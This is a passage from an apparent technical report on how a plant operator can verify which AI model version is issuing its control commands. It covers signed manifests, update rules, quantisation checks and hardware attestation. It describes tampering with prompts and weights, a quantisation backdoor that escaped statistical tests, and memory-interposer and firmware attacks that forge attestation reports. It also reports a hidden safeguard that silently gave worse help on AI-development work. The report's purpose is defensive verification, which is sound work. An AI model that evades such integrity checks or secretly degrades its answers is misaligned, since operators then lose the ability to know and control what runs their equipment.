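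A change to the model affects the plant in the same way whether or not anyone meant harm. If 28% of commands arrived in the wrong format, the plant would reject about 80 a day and hand over to its fallback controller each time. The operator would at least notice these rejections, but the plant would accept a correctly formatted command sent at the wrong moment.

### Unauthorised changes inside the provider

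On 14 May 2025, someone at xAI changed the standing instructions of its chatbot Grok without authorisation, telling it to give a particular answer on a political topic, according to the company's statement in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). For several hours Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, even when a baseball podcast had asked about a player's statistics. xAI said that whoever made the change had bypassed its review process for prompts, and it promised further checks on employees (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches*, 2025). xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, The Decoder (2025) reports.

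These accounts come from the company, which had an interest in blaming an individual. If they are accurate, twice in three months one person with access changed what a hosted model told the public without changing its weights. The public noticed because the answers were absurd. An instruction to keep a building half a degree cooler than necessary would have raised the electricity bill without producing absurd answers.

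xAI later published Grok's prompts. Publication lets outsiders object to an instruction, but it doesn't show them that the servers are using the published text.

Altering a model's weights to produce a particular effect is harder than altering its prompt, which is plain text, but the effect can be subtler. An employee, an intruder or someone at the cloud host with access to the stored files could change the room's k from 1.0 to 2.1, which is still just within the stable range. Every disturbance would then make the room swing between too warm and too cold for hours, perhaps without leaving its permitted temperature range. Comparing hashes would reveal this change, but not a hidden fault introduced during training, before anyone computed the hash.

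### Return to an old version

An attacker who can't forge a provider's signature may still be able to reinstall an old model that the provider signed. Suppose the provider once released the unstable version with k = 2.3, signed it, discovered the fault and replaced it. The old signature remains valid, because it shows only that the provider approved those weights at some time. Anyone who can put the old files back on the server can therefore bring back the fault. Staff can also end up serving the faulty version by accident if they restore the wrong backup or miss one server during an update.

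Outdated facts in a model's text can reveal that it is an older model, but a cooling command contains no such clues. One of the resellers that Wu and colleagues tested passed the first round of tests on GPT-6 Astra and failed the second. Some of its answers stated that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded and that the American football final of February 2026 had not yet been played, while other answers to the same questions were correct. This would make sense if the reseller had begun to send part of its traffic to an older model.

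### Routing that the provider discloses

Some providers switch models openly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with automatic checks for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a check flags a request, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) states that this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and that users will be told each time.

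That average could mislead an operator. At launch, Fable 5 passed most requests related to biology or chemistry to the older model, so a brewery or a water-treatment works might have got the older model for nearly all of its commands. Text outside the request may also trigger the switch. Anthropic says the checks for its later models, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, cover everything the model reads, including stored memory, so a line in an old maintenance log could change which model controls the plant.

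Fable 5 also had a safeguard that made it give worse help when it detected work on building advanced language models, without switching models or notifying the user. Anthropic had disclosed this in the model's system card, the long technical report that accompanies a release, according to Silicon Canals. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that researchers were still angry and that Anthropic soon changed the policy so that users would be notified.

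The company's developer account explained the secrecy in a statement that frb1 copied in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. It said that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so the safeguard has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one, it said, could be narrower and would interfere with fewer legitimate requests. This is a fair argument about misuse, but it can't justify secret changes at a plant, where the operator has to know when a command comes from a weaker controller. The operator can't learn that from a general warning in a technical report.

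Anthropic's arrangement for software developers comes much closer to what an operator would need. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a customer can list up to three models to answer if Fable 5 declines. A customer who lists none gets a refusal, usually with the category of concern. An overload returns an error instead of triggering a switch. Each answer names the model that produced it, and the customer pays that model's rate. A separate record lists every attempt.

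Even here, the plant's software has to read the model's name on every answer. A marker shows where one model took over from another, but for about an hour afterwards the service may send requests in the same conversation straight to the second model, and those answers carry no marker. Software that looked only for the marker would wrongly attribute them to Fable 5.

For a plant, a legitimate swap would need more than this. The operator has to know beforehand exactly which versions may answer, including their precision and standing instructions, and what will trigger a switch. It also needs the right to refuse, and time to test each alternative on its own equipment, including switching back and forth. In the room, any mixture of k = 1.0 and k = 0.7 is safe because both shrink the deviation at every step. But in plants with several interacting temperatures or pressures, two controllers that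 are each stable alone can make the loop unstable when they alternate. Each answer also has to include the exact version and the reason for the switch, early enough for the plant to reject the command and use its fallback.

The plant also needs a reason to believe the notice. A model name is only text that the sender fills in, and any reseller along the way can change it. One reseller that Wu and colleagues studied returned two names for the same requested model, a dated one on 101 answers and an undated one on the other 84, and nothing in the answers showed which was right.

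## Signed releases and the rule for accepting a new version

A plant cannot reliably tell versions apart by model name alone, so the usual solution is a short document containing hashes that cover the whole version. People the plant trusts sign the document, and a rule stored on site determines whose signatures are enough to accept the version.

### Giving a version an identity

Take a release of eight files. Six hold weights, the seventh holds the standing instructions, and the eighth holds the serving settings, such as numerical precision, sampling rules and the version of the serving software. The provider hashes each file to get h1 to h8. It then joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash is left:

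- eight files: h1, h2, h3, h4, h5, h6, h7, h8
- four pairs: h12, h34, h56, h78
- two halves: h1234, h5678
- root: the hash of h1234 and h5678 together

This structure is a Merkle tree. Changing one bit of any file changes the root, so the 32-byte root identifies the exact contents of all eight files.

A single hash of everything would do that too, but the tree also lets the provider prove that one file belongs to the release without showing the rest. An operator may want to read the standing instructions while the provider keeps its weights secret. To allow this, the provider hands over file 7 with the sibling hashes h8, h56 and h1234. The operator hashes the file to get h7, joins it with h8 to get h78, joins that with h56 to get h5678, and joins that with h1234 to get the root. If the result equals the signed root, the file is genuine. Doubling the number of files adds only one hash to the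 proof. The provider must add a random string to the short settings file before hashing it, so that the operator can't guess its contents from h8.

Hash trees also save time when the model is updated. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) estimates that hashing a 100-gigabyte model on an ordinary processor can take several minutes. An engineer who has changed one of eight files only has to rehash that file and recompute the three hashes above it. Several minutes per release is acceptable, but repeating the full calculation before every answer could take up the plant's entire five-minute step.

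The signed document, or manifest, contains the root, the model's name, a version number and an expiry date. Anything the provider leaves out of the tree can change without affecting the signature. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that attackers can hide a backdoor in a chat template without touching the weights. The template therefore needs a hash as well.

A manifest can also refer to a record of how the model was made. For *AIBoMGen* (2026), Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues built a training platform that writes this record itself, so nobody has to rely on the developer's account. The platform hashes the training data, the settings and the finished model, notes the software environment, and signs the record. The record covers only training, so a plant would still need the provider to sign the serving settings.

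### Model signing and the public log

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, publishes a format for signing models. Liu and Tsai report that NVIDIA uses it for all the models in its catalogue. The signer can use an ordinary key pair, a chain of certificates, or Sigstore, a free signing service.

With Sigstore, the signer logs in to an existing account, such as a company email account. The service issues a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that links the account to a new key. The signer signs the manifest, the service records the signature in a public log, and the signer's software discards the key. A thief has no long-lived signing key to steal, but anyone who takes over the account can sign. A plant that relies on Sigstore pins the account's name and the service's public keys.

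The log is append-only, so its operator can add entries but can't remove or alter one without leaving evidence. It is itself a Merkle tree, and its operator regularly signs the latest root. A plant can demand proof that a manifest is in the log, and for a log of a million entries the proof needs only about 20 hashes. Anyone who saved yesterday's root can also demand proof that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order.

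The log makes it hard to give one customer a secret version. A bribed employee, or a provider acting under a government order, could sign a special model for a single plant. The signature would be valid, and nobody outside that plant would see the model. But if the plant accepts only versions in the log, the special model needs a public entry, and anyone who compares the log with the provider's announcements will find an entry the provider never announced.

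This works only if someone checks the log. The entry is a hash, which shows that a version exists but not what it does. If a provider trains a separate version for each of its 500 customers, nobody will notice one more entry unless every entry names the plants it is for. The log's operator could also show one plant a false copy of the log. To prevent this, the plant can require independent witnesses to sign the same root, which confirms that they have seen the same log.

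### From a new release to an accepted version

The Update Framework is an open specification for distributing software updates safely even after an attacker has stolen some of the keys. It divides the signing among four roles:

| Role | What its holders sign | Where they keep the key | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of valid keys for every role | Offline, with several people | Replace all the other keys, after stealing enough root keys |
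| Targets | The hashes of approved releases | Offline, or with the people who approve releases | Approve a bad version, though delivering it normally takes the next two keys as well |
| Snapshot | The current version number of each targets list | Often on a server | Little without the timestamp key |
| Timestamp | A short-lived notice of the latest snapshot | On a server, because it signs every few hours or days | Hide new releases by renewing the old notice |

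Ordinary computers use these files to download programs safely. A plant with a hosted model can use them without downloading the model, because it needs only the manifest, which is a few kilobytes long. An update would go like this:

1. The provider builds the release, computes the root of its Merkle tree and writes the manifest.
2. The people who hold the targets keys examine the release and sign a new list that includes the manifest's hash.
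3. The provider's servers sign a new snapshot and a new timestamp.
4. The plant looks for a newer root file. It accepts one only if enough holders of the old root keys and enough holders of the new ones have signed it.
5. The plant fetches the timestamp, the snapshot and the targets list in that order. It checks the signatures and expiry dates, and rejects any file with a lower version number than the one it has stored.
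6. The plant stores the new numbers and the manifest's hash. From then on, it compares this hash with the evidence that comes with each answer.

The version numbers stop an attacker from bringing back an old, flawed model. If the unstable version with k = 2.3 was number 7 and its repair was number 8, a plant that has stored the number 8 will reject version 7 even though its signature is valid. The same rule also stops an honest provider that discovers a fault in version 8 from returning to version 6. The signers have to release the old weights again as version 9, so the signers must be available when a fault is discovered. Alternatively, the targets list can approve two versions at once, and the provider can switch between them without a new signature.

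Expiry dates protect against an attacker who blocks news of the repair to keep the plant on version 7. If timestamps last 24 hours, the plant will detect within a day that its information is out of date, but by then it may have acted on 288 commands from the unstable version. A one-hour limit would reduce that to 12, but a signing server failure lasting more than an hour would leave every plant with an expired timestamp. The operator has to decide beforehand whether the plant should then run the last accepted version or switch to the fallback controller. The plant also needs a reliable clock, because an attacker who can set it back can make an expired file look current.

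Requiring several signers protects against one stolen key. If each of three keys has a 2% chance of being stolen in a given year and the plant requires two signatures, the chance that a thief gets enough keys that year is about 0.12%, provided the thefts are independent. They won't be if all three keys are on the same company network. The plant can also still accept updates after losing one key, which it couldn't do if all three signatures were required.

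AI developers are considering similar protection inside their own organisations. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft security standard for AI laboratories, requires two people to authorise critical operations on the most sensitive models. For a plant, the signers could be the provider, the operator and an independent tester. If any two signatures were enough, the provider and the tester could approve a version against the operator's wishes, so an operator that wants a veto has to make its own signature compulsory.

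### Four rules for accepting a version

Four rules cover most of the range of ways to combine these tools. All of them assume that the plant also gets evidence of which version is running.

| Rule stored at the plant | What the provider can change alone | Attacks the rule stops | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hash of one version | Nothing | Any replacement, even by someone with the provider's signing key | Faults in the pinned version stay until someone installs a new hash |
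| One signer's key, held by the provider | Everything that makes up the version, at any time | Changes by anyone without the key | A stolen key, a hasty approval, a secret version for one plant, or the return of an old version if the plant doesn't check numbers |
| Two of three independent signers, plus a log entry | Nothing | Misuse of one stolen key; a special version that nobody else can discover | Two signers collude or approve a bad version in good faith, and observers notice only after it has started work |
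| The same signers, plus a seven-day wait and a test certificate | Nothing | Untested releases; a special version that takes effect before observers can object | Faults that the tests miss, and slow repairs |

If the provider signs k = 2.3 by mistake, every plant that pins only the provider's key may be using it within five minutes. Under the third rule, a plant accepts the version only if a second party also signs it, which helps only if that party checks versions before signing. The fourth rule adds a certificate that the version has passed agreed tests, and gives outsiders a week to ask about an unexpected log entry.

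The waiting period doesn't prevent frequent updates. If a provider retrains its model every day, as Luo and colleagues did, the plant can still receive a new version every day, each a week old, but the tester would have to issue a certificate daily.

Seven days, or 2,016 five-minute steps, is far too long to leave a faulty version running while it waits for an urgent repair. Operators can reduce the problem by making it easier to stop a version than to start one. For example, one signer might be enough to withdraw a version, and the plant would then return to the last version it accepted or to its fallback. Someone who stole that signer's key could force plants back to older controllers, which would be harmful but much less dangerous than installing a new one.

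The fourth rule looks like the best default for most plants whose provider updates the model more than once or twice a year. The third is reasonable where the equipment can do little damage. A pinned hash suits a plant that rarely needs updates and already has staff on site to install them.

### Differences between the signed file and the served model

A signature on a set of weights covers those exact files, but providers often serve a quantised copy. Liu and Tsai studied this gap in models that people download to run on their own computers. Developers sign the full-precision weights, and somebody else usually converts them to four or five bits per number before users run them. Whoever makes the copy could sign it too, but that signature would show only where the copy came from, not that it was faithfully converted.

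Repeating the conversion and comparing hashes can show a mismatch even when both conversions are honest and start from the same weights. Liu and Tsai compared two builds of the conversion software and found that 0.22% of the weights differed in one four-bit format and 0.056% in a five-bit format.

The cause is rounding. The software divides the weights into small blocks, searches for the best scale factor for each block, and stores every weight as a small whole number to be multiplied by that factor. The search repeatedly multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Some builds round once, after both operations, while others round after each. When two scale factors are almost equally good, this tiny difference can change which one the search picks, which changes the weights in the block.

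A mismatch therefore no longer proves tampering, and an attacker can try to hide changes among the differences that arise without tampering. Liu and Tsai found that these differences were small, with a median of 1.4% of the weights' standard deviation (their typical spread). Changing a stored four-bit weight by one step moved it by about 27% of the standard deviation, roughly 20 times as much, so a tester can count the large differences and raise an alarm when there are too many.

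How much tampering the test can catch depends on whether the tester knows which set-up produced the copy. For the two most similar set-ups in the study, the test reliably caught changes to 0.02% of the four-bit weights. A tester who didn't know the set-up, and had to allow for all five pairs used to calibrate the test, could reliably catch changes only from about 0.2%. The model had 1.1 billion four-bit weights, so about 200,000 random one-step changes could go unnoticed in the first case and about two million in the second.

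An attacker who chooses the changes carefully needs far fewer. Liu and Tsai altered only the numbers that represent a single word, and kept each change below the size that counts as large. The model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The attack worked on two of three prompts, and none of Liu and Tsai's three statistical tests detected it.

Statistics are therefore a poor defence against deliberate tampering, but a single compiler setting can make honest copies identical by forcing every build to round after each operation. Liu and Tsai used it to get identical files on two types of processor in all four formats they compared. When honest copies are identical, they share a hash, and changing even one weight changes that hash. The setting changed the model's score on a standard test of language prediction by 0.06%, too little to distinguish from zero. In September 2026 it was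 still not the default in llama.cpp, the widely used program they studied.

Repeating a conversion also requires good records. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of quantised models, and none recorded the compiler, processor and rounding settings. They tried to reproduce eight files from four collections whose publisher disclosed more than most. They reproduced one from the published information alone, and seven on a common type of processor after adding the rounding setting and the exact format of each part of the model. They also had to use the publisher's calibration data, a file that shows which weights matter most. When they recalculated that file for one model from the same text, the result differed slightly, which changed 141 of the model's 335 parts.

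The tester can't save much work by checking a random sample of blocks, because a careful attacker alters very few. If an attacker has altered m of N blocks and the tester checks k blocks at random, the chance of missing every alteration is about e^(−km/N). A model with seven billion weights has about 27 million blocks. If careless tampering has altered a million of them, checking 81 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one altered block. If only 100 are altered, the tester has to check about 810,000 for the same chance, and the accompanying Merkle proofs could take up some 650 megabytes.

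The remedy applies to hosted models too, though the exact percentages don't, because many providers quantise with other tools and on other processors. The manifest should list the quantised files the provider will serve and everything needed to reproduce them, and an independent tester with access to the original weights should repeat the conversion. This won't help if the original weights are malicious, since a faithful copy will be malicious too.

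Even a perfect match verifies only the file in storage. Spoczynski and Melara describe how an attacker can alter a model after the server has checked it but before the processor uses it. Ruling this out requires evidence from the processor or from the calculation itself.

### Replacing signature algorithms

Every rule except the pinned hash depends on signatures, which may have to stay secure for the 30 years a plant may run. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, but said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which are meant to withstand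 future quantum computers. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use.

An operator can't tell from this whether its own signature algorithm is affected, and nobody has announced a forged signature. The news is a good reason to find out which algorithms a plant uses and whether anyone can replace them, but not to disconnect the plant. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that on 2 December the US National Security Agency gave similar advice to operators of national security systems, telling them to list their public-key algorithms and decide what to do about equipment that can't be patched.

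A broken signature algorithm is worse than a stolen key, because an attacker who can calculate private keys from public ones can imitate every signer who uses that algorithm instead of only one. Requiring two signatures out of three gives no protection if all three signers use the same algorithm. Version numbers and expiry dates fail as well, because the attacker can forge the signatures on them.

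The operator has to replace the keys before an attacker can forge signatures. A plant accepts a new key remotely because holders of the old keys have signed it, so an attacker who can forge those signatures can also send a replacement key. The only safe repair is then a visit to the site. Replacing the keys in time gives full protection, because a forged signature is useless against a plant that no longer trusts the old key. Encrypted messages do not get the same protection, because someone who recorded them years ago may still be able to read them after the algorithm fails.

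NIST's post-quantum standards are the natural replacement, but they may not last 30 years either. On 30 November a group of cryptographers assessed a separate theoretical quantum attack, discovered by Anthropic, on the kind of mathematics behind ML-DSA, one of the new signature standards. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack would need vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already far from practical. The group advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards, choose the highest security level they can support, combine schemes based on different mathematics, and make each scheme easy to replace. An earlier attack, described in Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), significantly weakened HAWK, another proposed post-quantum signature scheme, but affected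 no production system.

A new plant could therefore require two signatures on every release, one with ML-DSA and one with SLH-DSA, a NIST standard that relies only on hash functions. An attacker would have to break both to forge a release. SLH-DSA signatures are large (roughly 8 to 50 kilobytes), but this hardly matters for a document that arrives once a day or once a month.

The plant's software must be replaceable too. A signed file can deliver a new key, but the plant can't check a signature if it lacks code for the algorithm used to make it. Operators can install code for several algorithms at the start and keep a secure way to add more. If old equipment can't accept new software, operators can put a small, replaceable computer between the equipment and the network. This computer checks the signatures and passes on only commands from accepted versions.

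## Hardware attestation of the running model

A signed manifest identifies the version a provider should be running, but the plant needs evidence from the processors in the provider's servers to find out what those servers have loaded. Many server processors can run software in a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose contents the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter. The processor can also sign a statement, called an attestation, about the software in that area. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that the technology lets one company run the chip, another secure it and a third control the data.

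On current servers, the protected area is usually a whole virtual machine, which is software that behaves like a separate computer. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP both encrypt the virtual machine's memory with keys that the server's other software never receives. Large models do most of their calculations on graphics processors (GPUs), so the GPUs have to be protected too. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), an Nvidia GPU in confidential mode starts in a protected state and encrypts its connections to the main processor and to other GPUs.

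### The exchange between plant and server

Suppose the provider serves the room's model, k = 1.0, from such a machine, and the plant has already accepted the manifest for that version. The steps below largely follow a server that Cai and colleagues built for language models, but add a nonce and the manifest.

1. The server starts the virtual machine. The processor hashes the first software it loads and keeps the result, called a measurement, where later software can't change it. In Cai and colleagues' server, the measurement covers the core of the operating system, its initial files and its start-up options.
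2. A program among those initial files checks the rest of the disk, including the serving program. The serving program then hashes the weights and settings and compares them with the manifest.
3. The serving program generates a key pair. The private key never leaves protected memory.
4. The plant connects and sends a nonce.
5. The serving program hashes the nonce, its public key and the manifest's root together and passes the result to the processor. The processor adds the measurements and signs the whole report. The GPU signs a separate report.
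6. The plant checks that the processor's maker certified the signing key, that the report incorporates the nonce and the public key, and that the measurements and the root match values it has accepted. It checks the GPU's report as well.
7. The plant uses the public key to set up an encrypted session, sends x = 2 and accepts u = −2.0 only through that session.

The report has to include the public key because a cheating provider could otherwise fetch a genuine report from an honest machine and present it as its own. With the key included, the plant uses the honest machine's key to set up the session, and the cheating machine can't complete the setup.

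As *PAL\*M* (2026) describes for Nvidia's H100, the GPU's report covers its start-up code, firmware and confidential mode. The report doesn't identify the model, so the plant can tell which weights the GPU received only by knowing which software loaded them. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) points out that the GPU's security depends on the virtual machine's, because the virtual machine has full power to configure the GPU.

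One exchange can cover a whole session, so if the plant opens one session a day, it checks one set of reports for 288 commands. Between checks, it relies on the protected memory to prevent changes to the weights after the serving program has hashed them. Comparing stored files can't prevent such changes.

### Measurements at an update

When the provider moves from k = 1.0 to k = 1.1, it starts a new virtual machine with a new key pair, and the report contains a new manifest root. The plant applies its acceptance rule to that root and switches to its fallback if the rule doesn't allow the new version. The signed manifest can also list the expected measurements of the serving software.

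A security patch to the operating system or the serving program changes the measurements even when the model stays the same. An operator that accepts only exact measurements therefore has to update its list of accepted values more often than the model changes. It also has to remove old entries, or an attacker could start a server with an old, vulnerable operating system and still pass the check.

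A provider could avoid the extra work by leaving the model out of the report. Its serving program could load any weights that carry the provider's signature, and the measurements would be identical for k = 1.0, k = 1.1 and the unstable k = 2.3. Every check would pass, but the plant would learn only that someone with the provider's key had signed the weights. For secret models, Cai and colleagues suggest that the serving program ensure that a given model name always goes with the same hash. Customers can then be sure that the model behind a name hasn't changed, although they may know nothing else about it.

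### Services that use attestation

Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs support confidential computing, so a provider can build an attested service from hardware it can buy or rent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) mentions a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute used confidential computing to run safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, without either side having to reveal its material to the other.

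Apple's Private Cloud Compute answers requests from iPhones and Macs that need a larger model than the device can run. Apple records the measurements of every software image for these servers in a public append-only log and publishes the images for researchers to inspect. A customer's device encrypts each request so that only servers running logged software can read it. The log guards against secret versions in the same way as a log of signed manifests. However, Apple also makes the processors and certifies their keys, so a customer who distrusts Apple cannot rely on an independent chip maker. Apple partly addresses this by having an outside observer monitor its inspection of new servers.

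Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Google's Private AI Compute are similar services. All three exist mainly to keep users' data secret from the company that runs the servers. The same evidence can show a plant operator which model set a room temperature, even if the operator doesn't care who sees that temperature.

### The cost in speed

Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown on one H100 GPU running Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from 2024. They used the serving program vLLM and encrypted connections in both cases.

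| Measurement | Simultaneous requests | Without protection | With protection | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9.2% |
| Time to first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16.2% |
| Tokens per second, all requests together | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15.4% |
| Tokens per second, all requests together | 64 | 971 | 943 | 2.9% |

At the single-request rates, a 50-token answer would take about 0.51 seconds instead of 0.43. The extra delay wouldn't affect a cooling plant with a five-minute step, and a machine that needs a command every tenth of a second couldn't use this model even without protection. The last row matters more to the provider, because a busy server produces 2.9% fewer tokens, so the provider needs about 3% more servers for the same work. These figures come from a single GPU. Running a model on several GPUs also requires encrypting the traffic between them,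 so the overhead may differ.

### Physical attacks in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have repeatedly defeated these protections with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. Two of the attacks below affected SGX, an older Intel technology that protects individual programs, on servers with DDR4 memory. The other two also work on servers with the newer DDR5 memory.

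| Attack | Affected products | Equipment and access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, 2025 | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Under $1,000, under 45 minutes | Stolen signing key and forged reports |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | About $50, brief access | Access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Under $1,000, about 15 minutes | Stolen signing key from a fully updated Intel machine |
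| DDRop, 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | $159 in parts, one brief visit and control of the server's software | Forged launch measurement on Intel TDX |

The times for WireTap and TEE.fail come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual. SecurityWeek reports that the Battering RAM researchers expected such attacks to come from rogue cloud employees, data centre technicians, law enforcement, or people who tamper with memory modules during manufacture or shipping.

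In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) exploited Intel's deterministic memory encryption, in which the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. While signing a report, the processor repeatedly looked up values in a table in memory. The researchers recorded the encrypted lookups, matched them to the table's entries and worked out the signing key from a single signature. With that key they could sign any report, for any machine. They also presented a GPU report from another computer as their own, and ran a language model service with no protection while passing Nvidia's attestation.

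In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) changed what the processor signs without touching the signing key. They built an interposer that makes the memory module discard selected writes. The old data stays in place and still decrypts correctly, and the processor can't detect that it is out of date. When Intel's trusted firmware blanks a table that controls which memory each virtual machine can reach, the interposer drops those writes, so the table keeps entries that the attacker planted earlier. These entries give the attacker's own virtual machine access to the memory where the processor keeps that machine's launch measurement.

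A dishonest provider could use this on the room's plant. It would start a virtual machine with the cheaper model, k = 0.5, and overwrite the measurement with the one for the agreed software. The processor would sign the false measurement with its genuine key, and the modified serving program could supply the nonce and manifest root the plant checks for, so every check in step 6 would pass. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that an optional Intel TDX mode with stronger memory protection prevented the researchers from reading another customer's virtual machine or switching it to debug mode. That mode does not prevent this forgery, because the provider is attacking its own virtual machine.

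Intel and AMD have mostly declined to address interposer attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research doesn't change the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation, as does AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, about an earlier attack on memory. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that an update can't change the memory encryption in existing processors. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* did announce firmware fixes in December 2025 for a different physical attack, although the company considered that one out of scope too.

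The weakness comes partly from protecting more memory. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel's earlier design for personal computers had stronger encryption but protected at most 512 megabytes. Intel gave up some guarantees to protect up to a terabyte, and for a large model the extra capacity matters more than the lost guarantees.

### When the provider owns the machine

Physical attacks matter a great deal when the operator suspects the provider and the provider owns the servers, because the provider then has physical access, unlimited time and control of the server's other software. They matter little to an operator who mainly fears hackers or a dishonest reseller, since neither can easily enter the data centre.

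Cost would not deter such a provider. If it spends $10 million a year on computing, saving 8% by diverting a tenth of its requests would be worth $800,000 a year, while the equipment for TEE.fail costs under $1,000. One stolen key can sign reports for all its servers until somebody discovers the theft and revokes the key. The greater risk for the provider is exposure, because several employees would probably have to install the interposer, run the false service and keep quiet about it. Attestation therefore still makes fraud harder than changing a line in a routing table, but the operator is relying on the chance that an employee would reveal the fraud as well as on cryptography.

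A provider that rents its servers from a large cloud company has less opportunity to cheat, because the cloud company controls the building. But the plant then needs evidence that the server is in that building. The Ritual engineer's post compares the evidence from three cloud companies. On Google Cloud, a report from Intel TDX carries no signature from Google, and the engineer could produce an identical one in a basement. Microsoft's Azure adds a signature that ties the machine to Azure, but Intel's measurement covers a layer of Microsoft software instead of the customer's own system. Amazon's Nitro signs one simple document and doesn't encrypt memory, so the customer has to trust Amazon from the start.

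Intel has published a format in which a data centre's owner can sign a statement that it controls a particular processor. The tools for it were not yet available when the post appeared. Chuang and colleagues suggest that customers could also list specific processors that are kept in secure locations and reject all others. For a plant, the operator or an independent inspector could choose those processors and seal the servers. This works only if the provider agrees to dedicate machines to the plant, and the processor in each replacement server would have to be added to the list.

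### Attacks that need no visit

Researchers have also broken AMD's protections with software alone, which further strengthens the owner's position. Tom's Hardware describes Fabricked, an attack through the motherboard's start-up firmware. AMD treats this firmware as untrusted because cloud providers control it, yet relied on it to lock the settings that route data to memory. Malicious firmware can skip that step, read protected memory and forge reports. *Mior* (2026) presents a second attack on the same routing system. This attack diverts the security processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls, so the start-up checks pass while important memory protections are missing, and the attacker can forge valid reports.

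*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack on Milan, one generation of AMD server processors. The attack extracts the secret from which a chip derives the keys that sign its reports. This is worse than an ordinary firmware flaw because an owner who has extracted the secret can install the repaired firmware and still forge reports for that chip. An operator can reasonably refuse all reports from Milan processors.

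Another recent attack, *SKYFALL*, lets privileged software read data from protected virtual machines on AMD processors. A provider that obtained the session's private key in this way could answer the plant from a different machine. Operators should therefore make someone responsible for revising the list of acceptable processors and firmware every few months.

### Faulty code and diverted requests

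A valid report from an intact processor shows which software started, but that software may still contain errors. The compiler bug that altered Claude's answers in 2025 would have passed attestation, because the faulty program was the one Anthropic meant to run. A hidden fault in the weights would pass for the same reason. Cai and colleagues note that customers can verify the serving program only if it is open source, though the model can stay private.

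Publishing a program file may not be enough either. The Ritual engineer's post reports that Google signs and publishes the start-up firmware for its protected virtual machines, but outsiders can't rebuild it from source code. It adds that Google's signed measurements don't cover certain configuration tables that the server's owner can pass to the virtual machine. These tables contain code, which could alter the operating system after the processor has measured it.

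Attesting one machine also does not cover requests that went to other machines. Suppose a provider has ten servers and only one can produce a valid report. If the plant checks that one in the morning and then accepts answers from any server at the same address, the other nine may answer its requests for the rest of the day. The plant can prevent this by accepting commands only through a session that ends inside the attested machine, which also keeps a reseller from reading or rewriting them. The attested program could still forward the request to a cheaper model, and only inspecting its code can rule that out.

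Even an attested session may send data to the wrong server. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) summarises research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with standard internet encryption. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection. None prevented an attack in which the customer checks a legitimate server but encrypts its data for a malicious one. The problem affected Meta's Private Processing and Contrast, a product from Edgeless Systems. For a plant, connecting to a known processor at a known site would be safer than connecting to any machine with acceptable software.

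### A certificate for each answer

The encrypted session is sufficient proof for the plant, but it leaves a regulator little to examine afterwards. Both ends of an ordinary encrypted session share the keys that authenticate its messages, so the operator could have invented the recorded answer. A digital signature on each answer solves this. The attested program uses its private key to sign the nonce, the reading x = 2, the command u = −2.0 and the manifest's root. The plant stores this certificate with the original attestation, so an investigator can later check both without trusting the operator's account.

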